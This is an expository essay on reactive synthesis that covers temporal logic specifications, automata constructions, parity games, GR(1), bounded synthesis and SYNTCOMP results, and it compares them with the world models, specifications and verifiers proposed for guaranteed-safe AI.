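# What decades of reactive synthesis suggest about provably safe AI

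## What is reactive synthesis, and what does it share with proposals for guaranteed-safe AI?

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a logical description of how it must behave over time. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem for digital circuits in 1957, and computer scientists have worked on it since. An engineer writes the description, and an algorithm either produces a finite-state program that satisfies it however the program's environment behaves, or shows that no such program exists.

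Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI), a family of proposals for AI safety, asks for something similar on a far larger scale. Its proponents want a mathematical model of the world in which an AI system acts, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system's behaviour in that model is acceptable, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure. If the similarity is real, we should be able to learn something about how the newer proposals will fare from more than sixty years of work on synthesis. How much we can learn depends on where the similarity holds, and we need some definitions to determine that.

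### Systems that run forever

A reactive system keeps responding to its environment indefinitely, whereas most textbook programs read an input, compute and stop. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical cases. At every step, the environment sets some input signals and the system responds with output signals. Because there is no final answer to check, correctness has to be a property of the whole infinite run. In this setting, a controller is a rule that picks the next output based on the inputs seen so far, using only a finite memory.

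The standard teaching example is an arbiter, which controls access to a resource shared by two clients, such as a communication bus. Client 1 raises a signal r1 to request the bus, and client 2 raises r2. The arbiter grants access with signals g1 and g2. It must eventually grant every request and never grant both clients access at once.

To write this down, most researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

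- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

The operators nest. G F p, for example, means that from any point on p will happen again, so p happens infinitely often. The arbiter needs three formulas:

- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)
- G (r1 → F g1)
- G (r2 → F g2)

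The first formula is what researchers call a safety property. If the arbiter ever grants both clients at once, an observer can point to the step at which the formula failed. The other two are liveness properties. No step shows that the second formula has failed, for example, because however long client 1 has waited, the grant may still come.

The simplest controller for these formulas, as Finkbeiner remarks, ignores the requests and grants the bus to client 1 and client 2 in turn. It is correct even though it issues grants that nobody requested, because none of the three formulas forbids them. An engineer who wants to rule out such grants has to add a formula, as Dimitrova (2025) does in *Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems (Part 1)* under the name "no spurious grants".

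Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, describe another controller, also with two states, which does listen to the clients. It keeps granting the bus to one client until the other one asks:

| State | Grant in this step | State at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A | client 1 | B if client 2 requests now, otherwise A |
| B | client 2 | A if client 1 requests now, otherwise B |

This controller works. Each state issues one grant, so the two grants never coincide. If client 1 makes a request in state A, it gets its grant in the same step. If it makes the request in state B, the controller moves to state A and issues the grant one step later. The same holds for client 2 with the states swapped.

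### Checking a controller

Model checking does this kind of convincing automatically, for a controller that somebody has already built. The usual method hunts for a bad run. It starts from the negation of the specification, which for the arbiter is

F (g1 ∧ g2) ∨ F (r1 ∧ G ¬g1) ∨ F (r2 ∧ G ¬g2)

or in words: at some point both clients hold a grant, or at some point a client asks and never gets one. An algorithm turns this formula into an automaton, a finite graph with certain marked states, which accepts exactly those infinite runs that can pass through marked states infinitely often. It then combines the automaton with the controller and searches the combined graph for an infinite path that keeps returning to a marked state. Finkbeiner and Klein carry this out for their small arbiter and find no such path, so the arbiter satisfies its specification.

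When such a path does exist, it gives the engineer a readable counterexample. Suppose a programmer tries to improve the controller by changing the table so that it grants client 2 the bus in the same step that client 2 requests it. If both clients request the bus in the first step and neither requests it again, the changed controller grants client 2 in that step and every later one, so client 1 waits forever. A model checker would return this path as the counterexample.

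### Building one is a game

Synthesis starts with only the formulas and has to find a controller that satisfies them. Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann (2018) explain in *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* why searching for a bad path is no longer enough. When the controller is fixed, only the inputs can vary, so one can search them for a sequence that violates the formulas. In synthesis, the outputs are undecided too. The controller chooses the outputs but not the inputs, so each output must leave it able to satisfy the formulas whatever inputs follow.

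That is the structure of a two-player game. In each round the environment chooses the requests and the controller, having seen them, chooses the grants. The play goes on forever. The controller wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification, and the environment wins if it does not. A strategy that wins against every possible play of the environment is a correct controller, and a specification is realizable if such a strategy exists. Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in this form in 1969. They showed that an algorithm can decide which side wins and that the winner can manage with finite memory, so a winning strategy can always become a circuit. (The computation turned out to be very expensive.)

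These games have no draws. If no controller wins, the environment has a counter-strategy, a way of choosing inputs that defeats every controller. So when a tool finds a specification unrealizable, it has shown that no controller can satisfy it, and an engineer can often use the counter-strategy to see why.

### Satisfiable is not enough

The field took some time to settle on this definition. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recalls that around 1981 Wolper and Emerson each concluded that a specification is realizable whenever it is satisfiable, that is, whenever at least one run meets it. A program extracted from such a run works only if the environment behaves as it does in that run.

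Take an arbiter with one client and the requirement "grant now exactly when a request comes at the next step":

G (g ↔ X r)

A run in which the client never asks and the arbiter never grants satisfies the formula, but no controller can enforce it. If the controller grants at the first step, the environment sends no request at the next. If it does not grant, the environment sends one. Either way the formula is false after two steps, so this is a complete counter-strategy. Pnueli commented that a specification of this sort "requires clairvoyance".

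In *Synthesis with Clairvoyance*, Kupferman, Sadigh and Seshia define a notion between satisfiability and realizability. They call a specification universally satisfiable if, for every infinite sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs satisfies it. The clairvoyant arbiter's specification is universally satisfiable, since anyone who has the full list of requests can write down the right grants afterwards. A controller can't meet it because it has to choose grants as the requests arrive, but the specification becomes realizable if the controller can see one step ahead. Kupferman and colleagues point out that real systems sometimes can, for instance when the environment buffers its actions.

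Whether a specification is realizable can depend even on the order of moves within a single step. *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) illustrates this with the formula G (r ↔ g), which requires a grant exactly when there is a request in the same step. The formula is realizable if the controller sees the request before it answers, but not if the controller has to move first and guess.

Foresight is no help with the next example, which comes from Dimitrova. Keep the rule that the two grants never coincide, and demand that every request receive its grant at the very next step:

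G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) ∧ G (r1 → X g1) ∧ G (r2 → X g2)

This specification is also satisfiable but unrealizable. If the environment has both clients make requests at once, no choice of grants satisfies it, no matter how far ahead the controller can see. An engineer can either go back to the weaker requirement that each request is "eventually" granted or add an assumption about how the clients behave.

### Assumptions

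Suppose the two clients never ask in the same step, written G ¬(r1 ∧ r2). The controller can then easily meet the demand for a grant at the next step by storing which client asked last and serving that client. Specifications in practice often have this form, "assumptions imply guarantees", where the assumptions are what the controller may rely on and the guarantees are what it must ensure. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) treats this form as the standard statement of the synthesis problem.

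Realistic specifications tend to need assumptions about the environment. Pnueli's arbiter follows a stricter protocol, in which only the client holding the bus can release it. His algorithm finds this specification unrealizable, because a client that never releases the bus starves the other one and no arbiter can prevent that. The specification therefore has to assume that each client eventually releases the bus.

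Kupferman and colleagues discuss a robot that must cross a grid of squares to a destination while the environment adds and removes obstacles arbitrarily. If the engineer assumes only that the first and last squares stay free, no controller can guarantee arrival, because the environment can block the way forever. If the engineer also assumes that all squares are clear infinitely often, such a controller exists. The added assumption is a claim about the robot's surroundings, in effect a very small world model, and the proof that the robot will arrive is only as reliable as that claim.

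### The definition of guaranteed-safe AI

World models are one of three components in the definition that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave to the family of proposals. Their position paper has seventeen authors, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the same Sanjit Seshia who worked on synthesis with clairvoyance. In plain words, the components are:

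- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee, open to audit, that the AI system meets the specification in that world model.

An AI system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced in this way. For a self-driving car, one of the paper's examples, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would cover the vehicle, other road users, the weather and the people involved.

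The formal version of the proposal, in the paper's appendix, is even closer to synthesis. It defines a policy as the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions from what it has observed and done so far, just as a controller chooses outputs from past inputs. A specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, which must fall in a permitted range. The arbiter is a special case in which the number is 1 if every run satisfies the formulas and 0 otherwise, and only 1 is permitted.

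For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions. Each distribution expresses chance, and the set covers whatever the modeller cannot put a probability on. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by listing everything a person might do and requiring the verifier to validate the specification for each possibility. The person then has the same role as the environment player in the synthesis game. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many outcomes.

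| Reactive synthesis | Guaranteed-safe AI | In the arbiter example |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | Safety specification | Never two grants at once; every request gets its grant eventually |
| Assumptions | World model | What the clients may do, e.g. that they release the bus |
| Controller | Policy | The two-state table |
| Model checker | Verifier | The search for a run that breaks a formula |

Two of the rows need qualification. The "safety" in "safety specification" is broader than the technical term. Dalrymple and colleagues use it to mean the most important requirements of correct behaviour, so it could include a liveness property such as "every request is eventually granted". A world model usually contains more than a list of assumptions does, because it also describes how the system's own actions change the world. The counterpart in controller synthesis is a model of the machine to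 be controlled, the "plant", which the engineer supplies along with the specification. Bloem and colleagues call the line between reactive synthesis and controller synthesis "somewhat fluid", since one can write a plant as temporal formulas and a specification as an automaton.

Some AI researchers now make this connection. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that can be formally analyzed, and that reactive synthesis and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could form two halves of one framework.

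The table doesn't show two differences that matter later. First, in classical synthesis the controller either satisfies the specification on every run that the assumptions allow, or it fails. GS AI also accepts an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and in some cases only an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation continues. Second, a synthesis algorithm constructs the controller, whereas the definition of GS AI doesn't specify how developers obtain the policy. They may train a neural network by any method and apply the verifier afterwards.

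## Why does it cost so much to compute a controller from a temporal specification?

Constructing the controller takes the most computation. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means an algorithm can do it in time doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, roughly 2^(2^n), and that on some formulas no algorithm can do essentially better. The result was discouraging, but earlier methods had taken far more time.

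### Church's problem and its first solutions

Church had no temporal logic in 1957. His specifications used monadic second-order logic, which has variables for time steps and variables for sets of time steps. A signal is then simply the set of steps at which it is on. Finkbeiner writes the arbiter's promise to client 1 in this logic as

∀x (R1(x) → ∃y (y ≥ x ∧ G1(y)))

or in words: for every step x with a request there is a step y, no earlier than x, with a grant. The logic can also quantify over whole sets of steps, which LTL cannot.

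Büchi found an algorithm in 1960 that decides whether a formula of this kind is true. Walukiewicz, in *Synthesis with finite automata*, explains why that did not solve Church's problem. The algorithm can tell whether a specification is universally satisfiable, as the clairvoyant arbiter's is, but not whether it is realizable. Solving the problem took almost another decade. Büchi and Landweber solved it with their game, and Michael Rabin solved it by treating a controller as an infinite tree. Each branch of the tree is one possible sequence of inputs, and the label on each node is the controller's output at that point. Rabin built an automaton that accepts exactly those trees whose every branch satisfies the specification. A controller exists if the automaton accepts at least one tree.

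Both solutions begin by translating the formula into an automaton over infinite runs, and this translation takes a prohibitive amount of computation. It works from the inside of the formula outwards and matches each logical operator with an operation on automata. The operator "not" takes the most computation, because the automaton that accepts exactly the runs another one rejects may need exponentially many states in the size of the original. "For every" is treated as "not, there exists, not", so a formula that alternates between the two quantifiers requires this step repeatedly. Starting from two states and ignoring constants, four such steps can produce automata with 4, 16, 65,536 and then a 19,729-digit number of states.

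A longer formula can contain more alternations, so the number of stacked exponentials has no limit. Computer scientists call such complexity non-elementary, which *Safraless Decision Procedures* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2005) defines as complexity that no stack of exponentials of fixed height can bound. Larry Stockmeyer studied the translation in a 1974 thesis and concluded that any search for an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed".

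### From a formula to an automaton

LTL has no quantifiers, which removes the tower of exponentials. Vardi's *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis* dates the decisive step to 1983, when he and Pierre Wolper translated LTL into automata with only a single exponential blowup.

Each state of their automaton stores a set of subformulas that the rest of the run has to satisfy. For G (r1 → F g1), the state only has to record whether client 1 is still waiting for a grant. In a longer formula, any combination of such obligations can be outstanding, and n subformulas have 2^n subsets, so a formula of length n gives an automaton with about 2^n states. Negation doesn't add to this number, because one can push every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of a signal.

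The resulting automaton is nondeterministic. In a given state, reading given signals, it may have several possible next states, and it accepts a run if at least one series of choices works out. Consider a formula that is true of every run:

X r ∨ X ¬r

At the next step the client either makes a request or it doesn't. An automaton for this formula starts by choosing between two states, one that requires a request at the next step and one that forbids it. For every run, one of the two choices succeeds, so the automaton correctly accepts all runs.

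### Why the automaton has to be deterministic

Suppose we play the synthesis game on this automaton, with the controller making the automaton's choices as play proceeds. If it picks the state that requires a request, the environment sends none, and if it picks the other state, the environment sends one. The controller loses the game even though every controller satisfies the formula. Vardi writes that "Nondeterministic automata have perfect foresight", but strategies have none. The choice is harmless when we examine a finished run, because we already know whether a request came, but in the game the controller must choose before the environment does.

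The remedy is to make no choice and keep track of all of them. A deterministic automaton can do this if each of its states is a set, namely all the states in which the nondeterministic automaton might be at that point. In the example it starts with both requirements in the set and drops one of them when it reads the next input. But an automaton with m states has 2^m sets of states, and here m is already exponential in the length of the formula. Ignoring constants, the growth looks like this:

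| Length of formula | States after translation | States after determinization |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2^3 = 8 | 2^8 = 256 |
| 4 | 2^4 = 16 | 2^16 = 65,536 |
| 5 | 2^5 = 32 | 2^32, about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 2^6 = 64 | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 |

Each extra symbol in the formula squares the number in the last column.

For infinite runs, tracking the set of possible states is not enough. For example, the formula F G r requires that r hold forever from some point on. A nondeterministic automaton for this formula waits in one state and at some moment moves to a marked state, where it can continue only while r holds. On a run where r alternates between true and false, the set of possible states contains the marked state again and again, but each time it comes from a new attempt that ends at the next step without r. The run violates the formula, but an automaton that tracked only the sets would accept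 it.

Shmuel Safra solved this in 1988 with a construction that arranges the sets in trees to distinguish a lasting attempt from a series of failed ones. It turns m states into roughly m^m, somewhat worse than 2^m, and Max Michel showed that no construction can do fundamentally better. The deterministic automaton also needs a subtler acceptance rule. Under the now standard rule, called the parity condition, each state has a number, and the automaton accepts a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For F G r, two states are enough. The automaton is in the state numbered 1 after each step without r, and in the state numbered 2 after each step with r.

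The blow-up also appears in a 2005 experiment cited by Vardi, in which Althoff, Thomas and Wallmeier determinized an automaton with 9 states and got one with 1,059,057. That is well below 9^9, about 387 million, but far above 2^9 = 512.

### The game

Given a deterministic automaton, the game is easy to set up. A position records the automaton's current state and whose turn it is, and the inputs and outputs of each round determine the next state. The controller wins a play if the numbers along it satisfy the parity condition.

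The automaton for the single promise G (r → F g) has two states, "clear" and "owed". A request without a grant leads from clear to owed, and a grant leads back. The controller has to visit clear infinitely often. To check whether it can, an algorithm works backwards. It collects the positions from which the controller can force a visit to clear, checks that the controller can force another visit from there, and repeats this until nothing changes. In this example, the controller can always return to clear by granting whenever it owes a grant.

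General parity games are harder to solve. The older algorithms take time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of different parity numbers, and a formula of length n can lead to about 2^n of those. So Vardi counts solving the game as another exponential step. The total time is still only doubly exponential, because raising the number of states, 2^(2^n), to the power 2^n gives 2^(2^n · 2^n), which is 2^(2^(2n)).

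Researchers have long wanted a polynomial algorithm for parity games. Calude and colleagues came close in 2017 with a quasi-polynomial one, and *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) proposes an algorithm that runs in time of order n²(n + m) on a game with n positions and m edges. But even with a fast solver, LTL synthesis would still take doubly exponential time, because the game to be solved is doubly exponential in size.

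The winner of a parity game can choose every move from the current position alone. Such a strategy is a finite-state controller whose states are those of the deterministic automaton, so every realizable LTL formula has a controller of at most doubly exponential size.

### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

This shows only that one method is slow. Proving that every method is slow requires encoding arbitrary hard computations as synthesis problems. A standard encoding uses alternating Turing machines, idealised computers in which two opponents take turns choosing the next step. With a tape exponentially longer than the input, these machines solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME.

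The specification requires the controller to write out the machine's whole tape, cell by cell, after every step of the computation. The controller makes one opponent's choices and the environment makes the other's. The formula has to relate each cell to the cell with the same number in the next copy of the tape, some 2^n steps later, but listing all the cells would make it exponentially long. It can stay short if the environment chooses which cell to check. The environment may mark one cell, and then the same cell in the next copy, and the formula requires only that this pair obey the machine's rules. Because the environment marks a cell after the controller has written it, the controller has to write every cell correctly. The controller can satisfy the formula exactly when the machine accepts.

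The bound that results doesn't rest on a conjecture, as the presumed hardness of NP-complete problems does. Some problems in 2EXPTIME provably need doubly exponential time, and LTL synthesis is at least as hard as any of them. (Vardi's timeline credits this half of the theorem to Rosner alone, in 1990.)

Some short formulas take a lot of computation because every controller that satisfies them is enormous. Suppose the environment sends any number of five-bit words, then raises a signal and sends one last word, and the controller must output whether that word has occurred before. There are 32 possible words, so the controller has to track which of 2^32 sets of words it has received. Each set needs its own state, because if two sets led to the same state, the environment could send a last word that belongs to only one of them, and the controller would give the same answer in both cases. The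 controller therefore needs at least 2^32 states, or about 4.3 billion. With ten-bit words, the minimum number of states has 309 digits, while the LTL formula is only about four times as long.

### Why checking is so much cheaper

A model checker searches for a single bad run of a finished controller, so no opponent can make a guess about that run wrong. The checker can therefore use the nondeterministic automaton and avoid the second exponential. If the formula gives an automaton with 32 states and the controller has 1,000, the checker searches at most 32,000 combined positions, while synthesis might have to build 4.3 billion.

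Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi's *Safraless Compositional Synthesis* describes the time needed to check a system against a specification as linear in the size of the system and at most exponential in the size of the specification. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula. It needs only a polynomial amount of memory because the checker can generate the combined graph piece by piece without storing the whole graph.

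Pnueli recalled in 2006 that his theorem with Rosner had "discouraged further research on the subject for a long time". *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that practitioners came to regard synthesis as hopelessly intractable. By 2006, Pnueli was working with others on GR(1), a restricted logic for which synthesis takes much less computation.

### Does the worst case mislead?

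Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi have argued for years that it is unfair to compare the cost of synthesis with that of model checking. In a paper with Piterman, they explain that the cost of synthesis depends only on the specification, while the cost of model checking also depends on the system, which may be far larger. For the formulas that make synthesis doubly exponential, such as those Rosner found, every correct system is doubly exponentially large, so checking a hand-built one also takes doubly exponential time. "In some sense," Kupferman and colleagues conclude, "synthesis is not harder than verification". Vardi also argues that engineers cannot do better by hand in the worst case.

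As far as it goes, I think nobody can fault this argument.

If a requirement can only be met by a controller with at least 4.3 billion states, the controller's size is due to the requirement, and no algorithm could produce a correct one with fewer states.

That size, however, depends on what one counts. A controller with 4.3 billion states needs only 32 bits of memory, one for each possible word. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, object to counting states at all because engineers build circuits and programs, which can be exponentially smaller than their state graphs. Measuring circuits or programs instead removes at most one of the two exponentials, because 2^(2^n) states still take 2^n bits. The controller in the example needs about a million bits with 20-bit words, which is trivial, but about 137 gigabytes with 40-bit words.

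It is hard to determine whether a compact circuit always exists. For specifications in CTL, a branching-time relative of LTL, Fearnley and colleagues prove that every realizable formula has a controller of polynomial size if and only if PSPACE = EXPTIME, which most researchers believe is false. Finding a family of realizable formulas without small controllers would therefore prove that the two classes differ. Fearnley and colleagues expected such a proof to be extremely difficult, so they suggest that the formulas used in practice may well have small controllers. This inference is weak, because the difficulty of proving that bad formulas exist is little evidence of how often engineers write them.

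A more serious gap in Kupferman and Vardi's reply concerns formulas that do have small controllers. The two-client arbiter needs only two states, which an engineer can write down in a minute. The classical algorithm still constructs the deterministic automaton, and Finkbeiner and Klein point out that it may return a larger controller than necessary, although its running time is optimal relative to the length of the formula. The original complaint therefore still holds for such specifications, because checking a hand-built controller takes little computation and synthesis may take much more.

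Bounded synthesis instead searches directly for small controllers. Schewe (2010), in *Software Synthesis is Hard*, recommends it because the amount of computation then depends on the size of the solution. Each candidate is easy to test, but the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of states. A controller for the two-client arbiter has, in each state, 4 possible outputs and a next state for each of 4 possible inputs. That makes 4,096 candidates with two states, about 34 million with three, and about 10^46 with ten. Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, show that once the size of the system is bounded, one cannot in general expect to do better than brute force.

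The reply also leaves out that engineers change a requirement when it turns out to take too many resources to meet. Someone designing by hand notices early that the controller would have to remember every word it has ever seen, and asks whether anyone needs that. A synthesis tool works from the formula as written and may run out of memory before it produces anything that would show the engineer the same problem.

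Kupferman and colleagues also make the empirical argument that worst cases are rare. The tool MONA, for example, is useful even though it handles a logic with non-elementary complexity. They attribute the slow progress of synthesis largely to Safra's construction, which programmers found very hard to implement efficiently, and to the complicated games it produces. This explanation fits the experiment with the 9-state automaton, and it was a reason to look for algorithms that avoid determinization. But the argument is about typical specifications, so only experience with real ones can confirm it.

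The brevity of LTL formulas also doesn't fully explain why synthesis from them takes so long. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) studies PPLTL+, a logic built from formulas about the past. Some properties have exponentially shorter formulas in PPLTL+ than in LTL, yet synthesis from PPLTL+ takes only single exponential time. The past is easier to handle because a deterministic automaton can evaluate a statement about it immediately, without guessing. However, an engineer can't simply translate every LTL specification into PPLTL+, because the translation makes the formula exponentially longer in the worst case.

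## How far did simpler logics and better tools bring synthesis?

Until the mid-2000s, researchers had synthesized only toy examples, such as controllers for a traffic light or an elevator. Twenty years later, the best conventional tools solve about four fifths of a public library of 1,586 specifications when given an hour for each. The typical specification there is still small, and in every case the tools start from a specification that has already been written.

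Feeken and Fränzle (2026), in *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints in the Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, sort attempts to reduce the computation that synthesis requires into three kinds: restricting the logic, representing the game more compactly, and limiting the size of the controller. They add that synthesis still lacks efficient algorithms for many applications.

### A restricted logic

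Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced GR(1) in 2006. A GR(1) specification has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", and both sides may contain only three kinds of formula:

- initial conditions, which fix what holds at the first step;
- step-by-step rules, which relate the signals at one step to those at the next;
- goals of the form G F p, which require p to hold infinitely often.

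The assumptions may restrict only what the environment does. An initial assumption can mention only inputs, for example.

The arbiter's promise G (r1 → F g1) fits none of these forms. Finkbeiner shows the usual way around this, which is to add an output h1 that is true as long as client 1 is owed a grant:

- ¬h1
- G (X h1 ↔ ((r1 ∨ h1) ∧ ¬g1))
- G F ¬h1

The three formulas together encode a two-state automaton with the states "clear" and "owed". The first two define h1, and the third requires the automaton to be in "clear" again and again. In LTL synthesis the algorithm has to construct such an automaton itself, which causes the double exponential. GR(1) avoids it because, as Bloem and colleagues point out, the user supplies the deterministic automata.

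Some requirements have no such encoding. GR(1) cannot express the guarantee "if client 1 sends infinitely many requests, it gets infinitely many grants" (G F r1 → G F g1). It also cannot express the requirement that a signal eventually stays on forever, although Rüdiger Ehlers later extended the method to cover that case.

### Three nested loops

A position in the GR(1) game assigns true or false to every variable. The controller wins if it reaches every goal infinitely often, or if an event that is assumed to happen infinitely often stops happening. This condition can be expressed as a parity game with three parity numbers, while an LTL formula of length n can lead to a game with about 2^n of them.

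The algorithm finds the winning positions with three nested loops. For each goal, the outer loop keeps a set of positions from which the controller might still win while heading for that goal. Each set starts with every position, and the loop removes positions until the sets stop changing. A position stays in the set for goal 1 if the controller can reach goal 1 from it and then move into the set for goal 2. The controller returns to goal 1 after the last goal.

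The middle loop works backwards from a goal to find out whether the controller can reach it. It starts with the positions where the goal holds and the controller can continue to the next goal. It then repeatedly adds positions from which the controller can force the play into those already found.

The inner loop lets the controller wait. Suppose the controller is an arbiter that cannot hand over the bus until a device signals "ready", and the specification assumes that the device is ready infinitely often. The arbiter cannot force the signal, so the middle loop alone would never add the positions where it has to wait. The inner loop adds positions from which the arbiter can keep waiting while "ready" is false and make progress once it becomes true. If the signal never comes, the assumption is false and the arbiter wins.

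Bloem and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs O(mnN²) symbolic steps for m recurring assumptions, n goals and N positions. Each symbolic step handles a whole set of positions at once, and the algorithm stores these sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compressed graphs of Boolean formulas. The algorithm has three nested loops, but the bound grows with N² rather than N³ because each loop can start from results of earlier rounds.

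Researchers often call GR(1) synthesis polynomial, meaning polynomial in the number of positions N, which is 2^v for v Boolean variables. GR(1) therefore removes only one of the two exponentials. Each client of the small arbiter needs three variables, r, g and h, so an arbiter for ten clients has 2^30 positions, about a billion, and N² is above 10^18.

Variables added to encode requirements also count towards N. Feeken and Fränzle mention a factory vehicle that must charge its battery in at least two of any ten moves. A straightforward encoding stores the last nine moves in nine variables, which multiplies the number of positions by 512.

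### The AMBA bus arbiter

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on an industrial design, the arbiter for the Advanced High-Performance Bus (AHB). This bus is part of AMBA, a standard from the chip designer ARM for connecting components on a chip. Up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, can start transfers to up to 16 "slaves", which only respond. The arbiter decides which master gets the bus next, and it must handle transfers of different lengths and masters that lock the bus.

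The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees, several of which contain one formula per master. One guarantee requires, for every master i,

G F (¬request_i ∨ owner = i)

so no master can keep asking forever without getting the bus. ARM's standard does not demand this fairness. Bloem and colleagues added it because otherwise the arbiter would not need to serve any master at all.

Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 masters, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. (Ten masters took less time than nine, and Bloem and colleagues did not know why.) Each additional master adds a request, a lock and a grant signal, which multiplies the number of positions by eight. From 2 to 12 masters, the number of positions grew by a factor of about a billion, while the time grew by a factor in the tens of thousands. BDDs kept the time from growing nearly as fast as the number of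 positions, but not enough to reach the 16 masters that the standard allows. The tool spent only a small part of its time finding the winning positions and most of it constructing the strategy, mainly reordering the BDDs to keep them small.

The synthesized arbiter is about as large as a hand-written one for one master, but it grows quickly as masters are added, while the hand-written one barely grows. For 10 masters, the synthesized arbiter is about a hundred times larger. A winning strategy usually permits many different outputs in the same position, so the tool had to choose from an enormous range of functions, and it had no good method for finding one with a small circuit. The resulting gates are also too complicated for an engineer to modify easily.

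A person who designs the arbiter by hand can treat all masters alike and reuse the design for any number of them, whereas the tool solved the problem separately for each number of masters. The controller it found does follow a recognisable plan. It serves the masters in turn, because the algorithm produces strategies that pursue each goal in order and then return to the first.

The results depend heavily on how the engineer phrases the requirements. Bloem and colleagues could handle considerably larger cases after adding a signal for "the current master is requesting the bus". Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger then wrote a version of the specification that takes less computation to synthesize, and according to Finkbeiner, follow-up work handled all 16 masters. So an engineer with a correct specification may still have to rewrite it to suit the algorithm.

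### Searching for small controllers

Bounded synthesis keeps full LTL and limits the controller's size instead. The tool fixes a number of states, searches for a correct controller of that size, and increases the number if none exists. There are soon too many candidates to try one by one, so the tool encodes the search as constraints for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a Boolean formula. An SMT solver does the same for constraints that also involve numbers and functions. These solvers can rule out many candidates at once.

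The unknowns are the controller's outputs and its next state for each combination of state and input. The constraints also use counting to ensure that the controller is correct on every infinite run. They use the same automaton for bad runs, and the same combined graph, as model checking. If a controller is correct, no path through that graph visits marked states infinitely often, and because the graph is finite, there is a limit on how many times any path can visit them. The solver tries to assign a number to each reachable position in the graph. The number may never fall from one position to the next, and it must rise at every step into a marked state. If a loop passed through a marked state, that state's number would have to be larger than itself, so a solution exists only for correct controllers.

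In the two-state arbiter from the first example, the marked states are those in which a client is waiting. No client waits for more than one step, so the numbers 0 and 1 are enough. No numbers work for the faulty version that leaves client 1 waiting forever.

This method needs no deterministic automaton, but it is better at finding a controller than at showing that none exists. If the solver finds no controller with five states, there may still be one with six, and ruling out every size up to the theoretical maximum is infeasible. Some tools therefore search in parallel for a counter-strategy for the environment, which would prove that no controller exists.

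Other tools limit the counter rather than the number of states. This turns the problem into a game where the controller only has to keep the counter within the limit. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, cite results from one of these tools, Acacia bonsai. Of 667 benchmarks it solved within about a minute, 546 needed a limit of 2, another 106 needed at most 5, and none needed more than 8. This supports the view that worst cases are rare in practice, although the benchmarks a tool can solve within a minute are likely to be those that need only a small limit.

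### SYNTCOMP

SYNTCOMP, the annual competition of synthesis tools, started in 2014 and added a track for full LTL in 2016. Tools have 3,600 seconds for each specification. In the realizability contest, they only decide whether a controller exists. In the synthesis contest, if a controller exists, they must also produce it as a circuit, which the organizers check with a model checker. The rules allow no wrong answers. If a circuit is too large to check, the organizers assume it is correct, which has happened only a few times. A second ranking rewards small circuits. A circuit as large as a reference solution earns two points, and smaller ones earn more.

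The figures for 2018 to 2021 come from Jacobs and colleagues. Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues give those for 2025 in *Natural Synthesis* (2026).

| Year | Specifications | Winner in LTL synthesis | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 286 | Strix | 267 (93%) |
| 2019 | 434 | Strix | 418 (96%) |
| 2020 | 434 | Strix | 424 (98%) |
| 2021 | 924 | Strix | 827 (90%) |
| 2025 | 1,586 | ltlsynt | 1,297 (82%) |

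Many specifications have a parameter, such as the number of clients, and the organizers generate larger versions once more than one tool solves the existing ones too easily. The falling percentages therefore do not mean that tools got worse. Results from 2019 and 2020 are easier to compare because the library did not change between those years. ltlsynt solved 361 specifications in 2019 and 398 in 2020.

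A bounded-synthesis tool led the field in 2017, but since 2018 the winners have gone back to deterministic automata and parity games. Strix uses newer translations that turn LTL directly into fairly small deterministic automata, without Safra's construction. It also builds the automaton piece by piece, solves the game on the part built so far, and stops as soon as that part determines who wins. Kupferman and Vardi had blamed Safra's construction for the slow progress of synthesis. Strix's success suggests that they were right about the construction, but that tools did not need to give up deterministic automata.

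Building the automaton remains the bottleneck for these tools. A separate SYNTCOMP track provides finished parity automata, and participants noted that most of the resulting games are easy and that reading the input takes the most effort. But the organizers could produce automata for only 121 LTL benchmarks in 2020, the track's first year, perhaps because the translation takes so much computation.

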